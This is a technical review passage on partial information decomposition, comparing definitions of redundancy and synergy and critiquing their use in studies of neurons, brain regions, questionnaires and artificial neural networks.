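X1 has 1 bit of redundancy with X2 and 1 bit of synergy with X3. When X1 is compared with X2 and X3 together, the two cancel and Hi-Fi gives zero for both. But in a non-negative PID, adding a variable to a group cannot reduce X1's redundancy with that group, so no such PID matches Hi-Fi on every comparison. Van Santen and colleagues found the same problem in 21 to 79% of random three-source distributions, depending on how they drew them, and in 51 to 100% of those with four sources.

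### Random distributions

For their main comparison, Van Santen and colleagues drew 800 joint probability tables at random, 600 for binary variables and 200 for three-valued variables. Half of the binary tables used a setting that tends to put most of the probability on a few combinations. The predicted order held in every case. BROJA's median position was 1.00 for binary variables, where it is usually very close to MMI, and 0.63 for three-valued ones. I_dep was near the bottom, with medians between 0.13 and 0.23.

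BROJA gave both redundancy and synergy in 91 to 100% of the random distributions, depending on the group, when only atoms above 0.0001 bits were counted. With a threshold of 0.001 bits, the range was 74 to 99%. Because BROJA gives both for most random distributions, finding both in a network is not evidence of any special organisation. Negative atoms were also common under the definitions that allow them, with at least one appearing in 26 to 97% of cases, depending on the definition and the group.

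These frequencies depend on how one draws the tables, and a trained network is not a random table, so Van Santen and colleagues also simulated systems with more structure. In one family, two binary sources each raise or lower the log-odds of a binary target by a fixed amount. A second family adds an interaction between the sources, and a third consists of Gaussian variables with random correlations. The table gives the average percentage of the joint information that each definition counts as synergy.

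| Simulated systems | MMI | BROJA | I_dep | Hi-Fi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, no interaction | 17.5 | 15.2 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Binary, with interaction | 29.5 | 28.1 | 21.7 | 18.1 |
| Gaussian | 29.9 | 29.9 | 23.1 | 20.9 |

Every definition gives more synergy when there is an interaction. But MMI gives about as much synergy without an interaction as Hi-Fi does with one, so synergy shares from studies that use different definitions are not comparable. In 46% of the systems without an interaction, MMI gives some synergy even though co-information is not negative, while Hi-Fi gives none.

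### Gaussian sources with varying correlation

The table compares I_dep with the other definitions on the Gaussian example in which I_dep's redundancy rises and then falls. The sources' correlations with the target are 0.6 and 0.4, and Van Santen and colleagues vary the correlation between the sources. The weaker source always provides 0.126 bits about the target. Redundancy is in bits, calculated from the formulas for Gaussian variables.

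| Correlation between sources | Hi-Fi | I_dep | MMI, BROJA and I_min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.043 | 0.126 |
| 0.24 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.126 |
| 0.50 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.126 |
| 0.67 | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| 0.80 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.126 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.043 | 0.126 |

The range shrinks to zero at 0.67 and widens on either side. Co-information is negative below 0.14 and above 0.90, so synergy exceeds redundancy there under every definition. With uncorrelated sources, synergy is 0.082 bits under Hi-Fi and 0.208 bits under MMI.

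I_ccs exceeds the top of the range when the correlation is between about 0.34 and 0.87. Its redundancy is then larger than all the information the weaker source provides about the target, so that source's unique atom is negative. This interval includes the point where all the non-negative definitions agree. In a similar system with source-target correlations of 0.8 and 0.56 and a correlation of 0.7 between the sources, every non-negative PID gives 0.271 bits of redundancy and no synergy, while I_ccs gives 0.335 bits of redundancy and 0.064 bits of synergy.

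### Layer 5b pyramidal cells

Pyramidal cells in layer 5b of the cortex receive input through basal dendrites near the cell body and apical dendrites farther away. Kay, Schulz and Phillips (2022), in *A Comparison of Partial Information Decompositions*, asked how the two inputs combine to make the cell fire. They used data from 15 rat neurons. Experimenters injected current into the cell body, to stand in for basal input, and into the apical dendrite. The experimenters then repeated the measurements while applying baclofen, a drug that inhibits the apical dendrite.

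Kay and colleagues divided the recordings into 120-millisecond segments, sorted each input into four levels, and used the spike count (zero, one, or at least two) as the target. They applied five definitions to the same probabilities. The table gives medians as percentages of the joint information, first for the values without baclofen, then for the change within each neuron with baclofen.

| | BROJA | I_dep | I_ccs | I_sx | I_PM |
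|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique to basal input | 49.7 | 51.9 | 47.7 | 18.5 | −27.8 |
| Unique to apical input | 0.7 | 10.3 | 6.7 | −24.2 | −67.8 |
| Redundancy | 11.9 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 38.3 | 86.6 |
| Synergy | 38.6 | 32.2 | 34.3 | 65.1 | 112.4 |
| Change in redundancy | −7.4 | −2.5 | −2.4 | +2.7 | +2.5 |
| Change in synergy | −14.9 | −10.6 | −9.9 | −4.3 | −6.5 |

I_PM and I_sx give far more redundancy and synergy than the other three measures. I_PM's synergy can exceed the joint information, which Kay and colleagues call seemingly nonsensical.

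The similarity between the BROJA and I_dep results is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. The admissible range cannot be wider than the information the apical input alone provides, which is a median of 16.3% of the joint information. In a typical neuron, any two non-negative PIDs can therefore differ by at most about 16 percentage points on any atom. They could differ much more on a system with two equally informative inputs.

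The definitions agree better on changes within neurons than on absolute values, but only for synergy, which falls significantly under baclofen in all five. Co-information explains much of this agreement, because it fixes synergy minus redundancy at the same value under every definition. The median of this difference was 26.9% without the drug and 13.6% with it. Synergy could rise only if redundancy rose by more than the difference fell. The definitions disagree about redundancy, which falls significantly under BROJA, I_dep and I_ccs, does not change significantly under I_PM, and rises significantly under I_sx.

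Kay and colleagues found the same division between definitions in a detailed computer model of a mouse pyramidal cell, which other researchers had run with 651 combinations of basal and apical input. Synergy was 46 to 52% of the joint information under BROJA, I_dep and I_ccs, but 72% under I_sx and 76% under I_PM.

The choice of inputs also mattered. The apical input had more unique information than the basal input when the analysis covered at most 140 active basal inputs, and less when it covered 150 or more. This reversal occurs under every definition, because the difference between the unique atoms equals the difference between the two mutual informations. The atoms therefore describe the cell under a particular set of inputs.

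### Regions of the human brain

Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022), in *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, divided the interactions between brain regions into redundant and synergistic parts. Such studies can use spontaneous activity, recorded without a task or stimulus. *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* explains that the regions' future activity can serve as the target because the brain's past partly determines its future.

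Luppi and colleagues found redundant interactions mainly in sensory and motor processing, between regions with direct anatomical connections. Synergistic interactions were associated with complex cognition. Proca and colleagues describe the resulting map as having high synergy in the frontal and parietal association cortex and high redundancy in the primary sensory and motor cortex. Luppi and colleagues also found that human brains use synergy more than other primates' brains do. Later studies of language models used their method.

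Van Santen and colleagues cite this work as an example of using MMI. Its main result is a comparison between regions, so it can hold even if the absolute amounts are wrong. But changing the definition can also reverse a comparison. Two Gaussian systems from Van Santen and colleagues give an example. In system A, each source has a correlation of 0.65 with the target and 0.30 with the other source. In system B, one source has a correlation of 0.5 with the target, the other has none, and the sources have a correlation of 0.6 with each other.

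| Synergy in bits | MMI | I_dep | Hi-Fi |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.361 | 0.107 | 0 |
| System B | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

A is more synergistic than B under MMI, but less synergistic under I_dep and Hi-Fi. Van Santen and colleagues also cite a result by Varley that synergy under MMI can increase when a system splits into separate units, as long as each unit's relation to its own past stays the same. This makes it harder to interpret synergy as integration between regions.

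Repeating the brain analysis with another redundancy function tests the result only if that function can disagree with MMI. For Gaussian data with a single-number target, BROJA and I_min must give the same answer as MMI, so their agreement would add nothing. I_dep and I_ccs would be more informative because they take the relation between the regions into account. Varley, Pope and colleagues (2023), in *Multivariate information theory uncovers synergistic subsystems of the human cerebral cortex*, found synergistic groups of regions with a measure that needs no redundancy function. This supports the existence of synergy in the cortex but does not repeat the comparison between pairs of regions.

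### A model with known equations

In *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings*, Hourican, Dignum and colleagues (2026) built a system whose workings are fully known and decomposed it with both I_min and BROJA. X1, X2 and W are independent variables, each with five equally likely values, and X4 and X5 are copies of W. Half of the time the target is a fixed function of X1 and X2, and otherwise it equals W. One source is X1, and the other is X2, X4 and X5 combined.

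I_min gives 0.408 bits of redundancy, 0.242 bits unique to the combined source, nothing unique to X1, and 0.839 bits of synergy. X1 alone therefore provides 0.408 bits, the combined source 0.650, and both together 1.489. The equations determine every probability in the system but not how much of the information is synergy. Given these totals, non-negativity allows any redundancy from 0 to 0.408 bits and any synergy from 0.431 to 0.839. I_min is at the top of both ranges, and BROJA cannot exceed it.

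To handle many variables, Hourican and colleagues compress all the sources but one into a summary with a few values. In the example above, this compression lowers I_min's synergy from 0.839 to 0.711 bits, an error of 0.128 bits, while the choice among non-negative definitions can change the synergy by up to 0.408 bits. As they acknowledge, their benchmarks test the compression and not the definition, because their "ground truth" is the exact value under the chosen definition.

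They then applied the method, with MMI, to questionnaires on depression and empathy. Synergy never exceeded redundancy for a pair of depression items, but it did for 71% of the 133 empathy pairs they could analyse. They report similar qualitative patterns under five definitions. Van Santen and colleagues reply that part of this agreement is automatic, because whether synergy exceeds redundancy depends only on the sign of co-information. Agreement on how the pairs rank by synergy share is informative, because the definitions could have ranked them differently.

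Kay and colleagues also concede that there seems to be no way to know the true atoms of a real system. They recommend BROJA, I_dep and I_ccs for data like theirs because the three broadly agree and fit what physiologists expect. Neither reason is strong evidence that the three are correct. Definitions can agree because the admissible range is narrow or because they share an assumption, as BROJA and I_min do on the AND gate. A measure chosen because it confirms expectations is also a poor test of them. A comparison can establish whether a particular conclusion depends on the definition. Here, the conclusion about redundancy under baclofen does, while the conclusion about synergy is the same under all five definitions.

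### Estimation error

The atoms can also be wrong because researchers estimate probabilities from limited data. More data reduces this error but not the disagreement between definitions. Kay and colleagues applied several definitions to the same estimated probabilities, which keeps sampling error from being mistaken for that disagreement.

Limited samples create apparent information. Newman and colleagues point out that even two unrelated processes seem to share some if one simply counts how often each combination occurs. For three variables with L values each and N observations, Van Santen and colleagues give the approximate bias of co-information as

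−(L − 1)³/(2N ln 2) bits.

With 1,000 observations, the bias is −0.0007 bits for binary variables and −0.02 bits for variables with four values. This negative bias makes synergy look larger relative to redundancy under every definition.

In one set of item triples from the empathy questionnaire, Hourican and colleagues report about 0.006 bits of synergy. With three answer levels and 1,973 respondents, the formula gives a bias of about −0.003 bits, so without a correction, sampling error could account for a good part of the apparent excess of synergy.

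They saw a related effect in the depression data. The average synergy share was about 8% in the full sample, but 19% in a group of 8,879 people without depression and 26% in a group of the same size with depression. They warn against reading these shares as absolute levels because they depend on sample size. Splitting people by their total score also changes how the items relate, so sample size may not explain the whole increase.

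Sorting continuous values into fewer categories discards more detail, but using more categories requires more data. Newman and colleagues recommend using as few as possible, ideally two. The number of categories made little difference for the depression items, where the synergy share was 19.3% with two answer levels, 18.8% with three and 19.0% with four. It could matter more for neural activations, whose informative differences may lie within a single category.

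Software is another source of error. Van Santen and colleagues found that dit's program for BROJA stopped more than 0.001 bits short of the optimum in 24 to 65% of their random distributions, depending on the group. The largest shortfall was 0.21 bits. In 10 to 24% of cases, the program returned a negative atom, which is impossible under BROJA's definition. They used a more exact solver for their own results. Published differences between BROJA and other definitions may therefore be partly numerical error.

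Treating the data as Gaussian avoids categories and needs fewer observations, but it captures only correlations between pairs of variables. In XOR, these correlations are all zero, so a Gaussian estimate would find no information where there is 1 bit of synergy. Newman and colleagues note that no redundancy function is in wide use for continuous data that are not Gaussian. Researchers have to either assume the data are Gaussian or lose detail by sorting them into categories. Either choice can introduce errors into the mutual informations that every definition then divides up.

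## Quantities that do not depend on the definition

Some combinations of atoms have the same value under every PID, so researchers can calculate them without choosing a definition. Co-information is the simplest example for two sources. *Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) introduces two more that work for any number of sources. It defines a Shannon observable as any function of the atoms whose value can be calculated from Shannon entropies alone.

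### Degrees of redundancy and vulnerability

An atom's degree of redundancy, r, is the number of sources that each provide it alone. Its degree of vulnerability, v, is the number of sources whose individual loss would make it unavailable. For the atom at {1}{23}, r = 1 because only source 1 provides it alone. If source 1 is lost, sources 2 and 3 still provide it together, and if source 2 or 3 is lost, source 1 still provides it, so v = 0. The table gives both degrees for all 18 atoms of a system with three sources.

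| Atoms | Number of atoms | r | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}{2}{3} | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| {1}{2} and similar | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| {1}{23} and similar | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| {1} and similar | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| {12}{13}{23} | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {12}{13} and similar | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| {12} and similar | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| {123} | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The average degrees, r̄ and v̄, weight each atom by its share of the joint information:

r̄ = Σ I(Xi;Y) / I(X1,…,Xn;Y)

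v̄ = Σ I(Xi;Y | all other sources) / I(X1,…,Xn;Y).

The first formula holds because, as in the proof with three bits, summing the information from each single source counts each atom once for every source that provides it alone, which is r times. For the second formula, source i adds to the others the joint information minus what the others provide together. This difference is the sum of the atoms that need source i, so adding over the sources counts each atom once for every source it needs, which is v times.

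Two definitions can divide the information among the atoms differently, but their atoms must add up to the same mutual informations, so r̄ and v̄ are the same under both. The proof doesn't require non-negative atoms, so it also covers the pointwise definitions. It doesn't cover Kolchinsky's proposal, in which the parts need not add up because it drops the inclusion-exclusion rule.

Three systems with binary sources illustrate the extremes. In COPY, all three sources equal the target. In XOR, the target is the parity of three independent bits. In UNIQUE, the target equals X1, and the other sources are irrelevant. In each system, the sources jointly provide 1 bit of information about the target.

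| System | Each source alone | Each source given the others | r̄ | v̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| XOR | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 |
| UNIQUE | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The calculation needs only 2n + 1 mutual informations, or 19 for nine sources, so it stays practical where a full decomposition is not.

### The redundancy-synergy index

Neuroscientists have long used the redundancy-synergy index, which is the sum of the information each source provides alone, minus the joint information. It equals (r̄ − 1) times the joint information, and for two sources it is the co-information. Its meaning for more sources was unclear until Gutknecht and colleagues showed that it weights each atom by r − 1, where r is the number of single sources that provide the atom. With three sources, information available from all three counts twice, information available from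 exactly two counts once, information available from exactly one doesn't count, and information available from no single source counts −1. A high index can therefore mean a lot of information available from two sources or less information available from many.

They also define a dual index, (1 − v̄) times the joint information, which weights each atom by 1 − v. Inverting the lattice exchanges the two degrees. *Characterising high-order interdependence via entropic conjugation* (2024) uses the same inversion, which swaps redundancy and synergy, to relate several older measures.

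If no atom is negative, the averages also limit the shares. At least 1 − r̄ of the information is not available from any single source, and at least 1 − v̄ survives the loss of any one source. When r̄ is above 1, at least (r̄ − 1)/(n − 1) of the information is available from two or more sources individually. Negative atoms can break these guarantees. For the XOR of two inputs, r̄ is 0, so the first bound would make the whole bit synergistic, but I_sx assigns only 0.415 bits to synergy.

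The guarantee of redundancy is weak when there are many sources. Gutknecht and colleagues measured the information that each of 62 cortical regions receives from the other 61, using magnetic recordings of brain activity from 54 resting adults. The average r̄ of 2.88 guarantees redundancy for only 1.88/60, about 3%, of the information. The average v̄ of 0.55 guarantees that 45% would survive the loss of any one region. Redundancy was highest in sensorimotor and parietal regions. The sensorimotor result agrees with the map by Luppi and colleagues, which relied on MMI, although the new analysis also assumes linear, Gaussian signals.

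### Synergy that survives the loss of a source

Information from three or more sources can be synergistic without being fragile, although researchers often describe synergy as fragile. That description is correct for two sources, because the only synergistic atom requires both.

To build an example, let Y and K be independent and equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and let

X1 = K, X2 = K + Y, X3 = K + 2Y,

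where sums wrap around so that 3 becomes 0 and 4 becomes 1. K hides Y in each source, so no source provides anything alone. Any two sources reveal Y, because their difference is Y or 2Y. The joint information is 1.585 bits, and r̄ and v̄ are both 0. Every non-negative PID must place all 1.585 bits at {12}{13}{23}, the only atom with both degrees equal to zero.

Three-source XOR also has r̄ = 0, so the redundancy-synergy index is negative for both systems. But losing one source removes no information about the target in this system, whereas it removes all of it in XOR. The dual index is positive for this system and negative for XOR. Information that two single sources each provide is always robust, and information that needs two particular sources is always synergistic, but neither converse holds.

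Error-correcting codes rely on the same distinction. Gutknecht and colleagues analyse a Hamming code, which adds three check bits to a four-bit message so the receiver can correct one error. The sources are the seven received bits and the target is one bit of the message. Without noise, r̄ is 1, because only one received bit shows the target directly, and v̄ is 0, because the receiver can reconstruct the target from the other bits. As the noise grows, r̄ falls and then returns to 1, while v̄ rises to a peak and then settles near 1. For some noise levels both rise together, so neither is simply the reverse of the other.

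### An image classifier

Gutknecht and colleagues trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the networks reached 95.5% accuracy on test images. Each network has five fully connected hidden layers, three of which have five neurons each. The sources are the neurons in one of these three layers, and the target is the correct digit.

In a deterministic network with continuous activations, mutual information can be infinite. Each activation was therefore rounded at random to one of the two nearest of eight levels, in both training and analysis. The 60,000 training images were treated as the whole population, which removes sampling error but limits the results to how the networks encode those images. Networks with six or ten levels showed the same main trends.

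Redundancy rose sharply in all three layers during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It then levelled off in the first layer, but dipped and rose again in the two deeper ones. By the end of training (10,000 epochs), the first layer had less redundancy than either deeper layer in every run, but the order of the deeper two varied. Vulnerability fell over training in every layer and every run, and stayed highest in the first layer. So under every definition, information about the digit came to depend less on particular neurons.

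The researchers then removed neurons one at a time by setting their activation to zero. Each neuron's contribution to v̄ predicted the drop in test accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 in the three layers. Weight sizes, activation statistics and a common gradient-based score didn't consistently predict this drop. In further networks, they silenced one random neuron in a layer for each image during training. This reduced that layer's vulnerability roughly a hundredfold and left accuracy almost unchanged. Removing a neuron from such a layer then lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9% in the ordinary networks.

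The link arises because removing neuron i raises the remaining uncertainty about the target by I(Xi;Y | all other neurons), and no retraining of the later layers can recover that information. The actual damage can be greater, because later layers with fixed weights may not use the copies that remain. The network as it stands may therefore still need a neuron with low vulnerability. Vulnerability also measures the effect of removing only one neuron at a time. If two neurons are exact copies, each has zero vulnerability, even if removing both would be disastrous.

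### An autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, and then reconstructs it. Gutknecht and colleagues trained one on small colour photographs of faces. It had three convolutional layers before the bottleneck and three after. They treated the input image as the target and every activation as a source, with up to 2,048 sources in the largest layers.

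With a bottleneck of 128 neurons, redundancy rose within the first epoch in every layer except the first, and then stayed nearly constant. It was higher in the layers after the bottleneck than in layers of the same size before it. Gutknecht and colleagues suggest that the later layers hold less information about the image in the same number of neurons, which allows more repetition. Vulnerability was practically zero in all layers throughout training.

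That zero is easy to get because the target is one of 100,000 equally likely training images, and identifying it takes only 16.6 bits. A neuron with eight levels can carry up to 3 bits, and with hundreds of neurons, the others will almost always identify the image if one is lost. Identifying a known image is also much easier than reconstructing it, so the zero doesn't show that the reconstruction would survive damage.

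Among the smaller bottlenecks, with 12, 16 or 20 neurons, the larger ones ended training with more redundancy and less vulnerability, and median vulnerability differed by about a factor of 100. Early in training, vulnerability in the smaller bottlenecks briefly rose to about 1 while redundancy fell. At that stage, total information dropped below 1 bit in some runs, possibly because only a few neurons responded, and only to a few images.

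### What the averages hide

The two-bit copy and the system with a shared bit and an XOR bit show what r̄ and v̄ leave out. In both systems, each source provides 1 bit alone and the pair provides 2. Each source therefore adds 2 − 1 = 1 bit to the other, and

r̄ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, v̄ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

Under BROJA and I_dep, the two-bit copy has 2 bits of unique information, while the other system has 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. The average r is the same in both systems because 1 bit of redundancy (r = 2) and 1 bit of synergy (r = 0) average to r = 1, the value for unique information.

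With two sources, v̄ adds nothing to r̄. Writing I for the joint information,

r̄ + v̄ = (2R + U1 + U2)/I + (U1 + U2 + 2S)/I = 2.

The two numbers then contain only the ratio of co-information to joint information, and they become separate quantities only from three sources on.

Gutknecht and colleagues give a similar example with four sources. X1 and X2 are independent bits whose XOR is half of the target, and X3 and X4 are copies of the other half. All four sources together have r̄ = 1 and v̄ = 1, but the first pair has r̄ = 0 and v̄ = 2, and the second pair has r̄ = 2 and v̄ = 0. Analysing subsets reveals the mixture here because different sources carry the two kinds of information. It can't do so when each source carries both, as in the system with a shared bit and an XOR bit.

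### O-information

O-information, introduced in *Quantifying High-order Interdependencies via Multivariate Extensions of the Mutual Information* (2019), has no target. For a set of variables with joint entropy H, it is the difference between two measures of their overall dependence:

Ω = TC − DTC

TC = Σ H(Xi) − H

DTC = H − Σ H(Xi | all other variables).

The total correlation, TC, is the sum of the variables' individual entropies minus their joint entropy. The dual total correlation, DTC, is the joint entropy minus the parts of it that are private to single variables. For three copies of a fair bit, TC = 3 − 1 = 2 and DTC = 1 − 0 = 1, so Ω = TC − DTC = 1. For two independent fair bits and their XOR, TC = 3 − 2 = 1 and DTC = 2 − 0 = 2, so Ω = −1. A positive Ω means that redundancy dominates, and a negative Ω means that synergy dominates.

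With three variables, O-information (Ω) equals co-information, whichever variable is the target. *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence* (2024) proves that the redundancy-synergy index and Ω always agree in this case but generally differ with more variables. If three sources are copies of one bit and the target is an unrelated coin, the index is 0 because the sources provide no information about the target, but Ω for all four variables is 1. Positive Ω among neurons can therefore come from repetition unrelated to the task.

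According to *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026), about 63% of the space of possible systems, by volume, has negative O-information (Ω), so a negative value alone is weak evidence of special organisation. Riedl and Rosas recommend comparing the value with that of a random system of the same size. They also advise reporting the total strength of dependence, because Ω can fall either when synergy grows or when redundancy shrinks. According to *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026), invertible transformations of single variables leave Ω unchanged, but it is hard to estimate from continuous data, and doing so often requires Gaussian assumptions.

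### Grokking

Grokking occurs when a network suddenly improves on new examples long after it has memorised its training data. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, studied it in a two-layer network that learns to add numbers modulo 97. They grouped its 250 neurons into ten clusters and tracked O-information through training. They found distinct phases before the network generalised, with early peaks in synergy that could help predict grokking. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, and the choice of initial weights could strengthen the synergistic phase. They concluded that synergistic interactions between neurons cause the transition.

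The measurements support the prediction better than the causal claim, since a peak that comes before a change may not have caused it. The estimate also uses a Gaussian copula, which rescales each variable to a Gaussian and then captures only correlations between pairs, so it would miss a pure XOR relation. Grouping the neurons also hides any synergy within a cluster.

Riedl and Rosas cite this study as partial support for their conjecture that grokking is a transition from redundancy to synergy. They propose a test that doesn't depend on the choice of PID. The O-information of the hidden layer should change from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy, and penalising that change should delay the jump. If the O-information drifts smoothly along with training accuracy, the conjecture is wrong. The early peaks in this study don't show the predicted change of sign, so the test remains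 to be done.

Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025) later found a change in the opposite direction in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*. They trained classifiers built from tensor networks, a technique from quantum physics, and measured O-information among the three output scores. On images of dresses, sneakers and bags, O-information jumped from negative to positive around the eighth or ninth sweep of training, when the classifier began to generalise. On satellite images of farmland, where the classifier overfitted, it rose around sweep 46 but stayed negative.

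The two studies measure different variables, so they don't contradict each other. A classifier that reliably picks one class has output scores that largely determine each other, so redundancy among them is unsurprising, whatever the hidden neurons do. The evidence from the tensor networks is also limited, because it compares two quite different tasks and even the classifier that generalised recognised fewer than 10% of the bags in the test set.

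### When one source provides almost nothing

Riedl and Rosas also argue that synergy can be independent of the definition. MMI is an upper bound on redundancy, so if one source alone provides almost no information, redundancy must be close to zero and the choice of measure hardly affects synergy.

The argument follows from the admissible range. Synergy is

S = I(X1;Y|X2) − U1,

and U1 lies between 0 and I(X1;Y). Synergy is therefore known to within I(X1;Y) bits, and if X1 provides nothing alone, synergy is exactly what X1 adds to X2. The argument needs only the Williams and Beer axioms.

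Even when a source provides almost nothing alone, definitions can disagree substantially about synergy if the source also adds little to the other source. If X1 provides 0.01 bits alone and adds 0.5 bits to what X2 provides, synergy lies between 0.49 and 0.5 bits. If X1 adds only 0.012 bits, synergy could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.012 bits, a sixfold difference. Researchers can calculate what a source provides alone and what it adds for any pair of network components, so they can check how far the definitions could disagree.

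The argument need not apply to the pointwise measures because, as Liardi and colleagues note, they do not satisfy the monotonicity inequality that makes MMI an upper bound. When one source equals the target and the other is an irrelevant coin flip, the axioms require zero synergy, but I_sx and I_PM both give positive synergy.

I_ccs gives zero redundancy whenever a source has exactly zero information, because all of that source's local terms are then zero. But its value can jump as soon as the source has any information. For example, let Y and X2 be fair bits that match 50.1% of the time, and let X1 be 1 only when both are 1. X2 provides about three millionths of a bit about Y, so the axioms fix synergy at 0.19 bits, but I_ccs gives a redundancy of about −0.04 bits and a synergy of about 0.15. The tiny correlation between X2 and Y gives X2's local terms a sign, so the sign rule includes large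 terms that it would otherwise leave out.

Riedl and Rosas apply their argument to an experiment by Riedl and Weidmann, in which people answered questions alone and with an AI assistant. The sources are the human and the AI, and the target is the outcome. On the hardest questions, people working alone provide almost no information about the outcome, so redundancy is near zero. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, and Riedl and Rosas attribute the remaining gain mainly to synergy.

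This application is less secure than the mathematics. If the AI's solo answer is wrong on every selected question, its success or failure never varies, so it provides no information, alone or combined with the human's contribution, and synergy is zero. The AI's messages do vary, and they may carry information about the outcome even when the solo answers are wrong. The improvement also compares working alone with working together, whereas synergy concerns how two sources jointly relate to a target. Riedl and Rosas mention that the experiment's analysis included a formal PID with positive synergy. That is more direct evidence, but whether that result depends on the definition would have to be checked against the admissible range for those data.

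## Synergy and redundancy measured in neural networks

Most studies of artificial neural networks report redundancy and synergy as separate numbers, which requires choosing a definition. The choice of sources and target can matter as much. A definition that works well when the target is a single label can mislead when the target is a whole layer.

### Pairs of neurons and the digit label

In an early study of this kind, *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017) trained 100 restricted Boltzmann machines on the handwritten digits of MNIST. These networks have a single hidden layer and model images and labels jointly. Each had 20 hidden neurons that were either on or off. The researchers used the I_min definition, with two hidden neurons as the sources and the digit as the target, and averaged the atoms over many pairs at several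 points in training. To correct for limited sampling, they shuffled the data repeatedly and subtracted the average value they measured on the shuffled data.

Early in training, redundancy was the largest part. Unique information later overtook it, which Tax and colleagues interpret as neurons specialising. Synergy and joint information rose throughout. Midway through training, about half the neurons began to lose information about the digit while the others kept gaining it.

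The paper reports that BROJA and I_ccs gave "qualitatively identical results" but prints no values. Part of the finding follows without those values. If redundancy is the largest part in the early phase, it exceeds synergy, so co-information (redundancy minus synergy) is positive. Co-information is the same under every definition, so redundancy exceeds synergy under all of them. Whether redundancy also exceeds unique information in that phase depends on the definition. The lead of unique information in the later phase is more robust, because BROJA and I_dep never give more redundancy or synergy than I_min, so unique information would lead by at least as much under either of them.

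Tax and colleagues also trained networks with up to 500 hidden neurons. As the networks grew, the error rate fell from about 20% to about 5%, although each neuron provided less information about the digit. For larger groups of neurons, they defined synergy as the joint information minus the most that the group can provide with one neuron missing, taking this maximum separately for each outcome. Synergy's share of the joint information fell from around 20% for pairs to 1–2% for groups of ten. This share peaked in larger networks for larger groups, and they concluded that bigger networks spread information over more neurons.

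This measure gives a group zero synergy if any single neuron adds nothing to the others, however much the others depend on each other. Synergy is also zero in the earlier example where any two of three sources reveal the target, even though no source provides any information about it alone. Low values for large groups are therefore weak evidence that the neurons do not work together.

### Networks that learn several tasks

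Proca and colleagues asked what makes a network synergistic. A network that learns two tasks can use separate neurons for each task, which they associate with unique information, or the same neurons for both, which they associate with synergy. Their networks had one or two layers of ten neurons. The sources were usually two neurons in one layer, and the target was the joint state of the next layer. They averaged over pairs and reported each atom as a share of the joint information.

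In the first experiments, networks learned either XOR or COPY, which repeats the first of two input bits. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised redundancy in the hidden layers on both tasks. Removing neurons one by one from the trained networks hurt performance more when the most synergistic neurons were removed first than when the least synergistic were, especially on XOR.

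In the second set, agents in a simulated arena learned the same kind of task by trial and error. The objects around an agent represented the input bits, and the agent had to walk forwards or backwards to a reward. Synergy rose when agents moved from a two-bit XOR to a three-bit XOR, which they never fully mastered. It did not rise significantly when only the walking distance increased.

The third set of experiments trained recurrent networks, whose hidden layer feeds back into itself, on pairs of decision tasks that used either the same group of inputs or different groups. When the tasks used different groups, networks that learned both at once had more synergy and higher accuracy than networks that learned one after the other and partly forgot the first. When both tasks used the same group, it made little difference whether networks learned them together or in sequence.

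Proca and colleagues sorted activations into a few bins for the first two sets, and several ways of binning gave similar results. They used a Gaussian copula for the third set.

### Why agreement between I_min and MMI is weak evidence

Proca and colleagues knew that definitions can disagree strongly. They chose I_min and MMI because earlier brain studies had used them and both are practical with many sources. The two measures gave consistent results, with slightly more synergy under MMI.

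The slight difference is mathematically necessary, because no non-negative PID gives more synergy than MMI. The consistency is also unsurprising, because both measures compare only amounts of information, and they gave identical atoms for the AND gate, the two-bit copy, SUM and several other small systems. Checking with BROJA, I_dep or I_ccs would have been a real test, because these measures assign no redundancy or synergy to the two-bit copy.

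Suppose one neuron carries a bit for the first task, another carries an independent bit for the second, and the next layer encodes both. This is the two-bit copy applied to a network. It is the clearest case of specialised neurons, yet I_min and MMI assign no unique information to either neuron.

| What the next layer registers | I_min and MMI | BROJA, I_dep and I_ccs |
|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 1 redundant, 1 synergistic | 1 unique to each source |
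| The first bit only | 1 unique to the first source | 1 unique to the first source |

I_min and MMI therefore cannot reliably distinguish the two strategies that Proca and colleagues set out to compare. High synergy in a network that handles two groups of inputs could mean that its neurons combine the groups or that different neurons specialise in different inputs.

The same problem affects a finding about the input bits. With dropout, networks that learned COPY lost both redundancy and synergy between the two inputs, while networks that learned XOR did not. If the first layer goes from encoding both bits to encoding only the relevant one, I_min and MMI show a loss of both redundancy and synergy. The other three definitions show only a loss of the irrelevant bit's unique information. Under all five definitions, the layer no longer carries information about the irrelevant bit.

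For the recurrent networks, Proca and colleagues used only MMI, arguing that I_min is very similar for Gaussian variables. But Barrett's proof covers only single-number targets, and the target here is a layer of ten neurons, so MMI may count unique information as synergy. The exact formula for BROJA with Gaussian vectors would make this easy to check.

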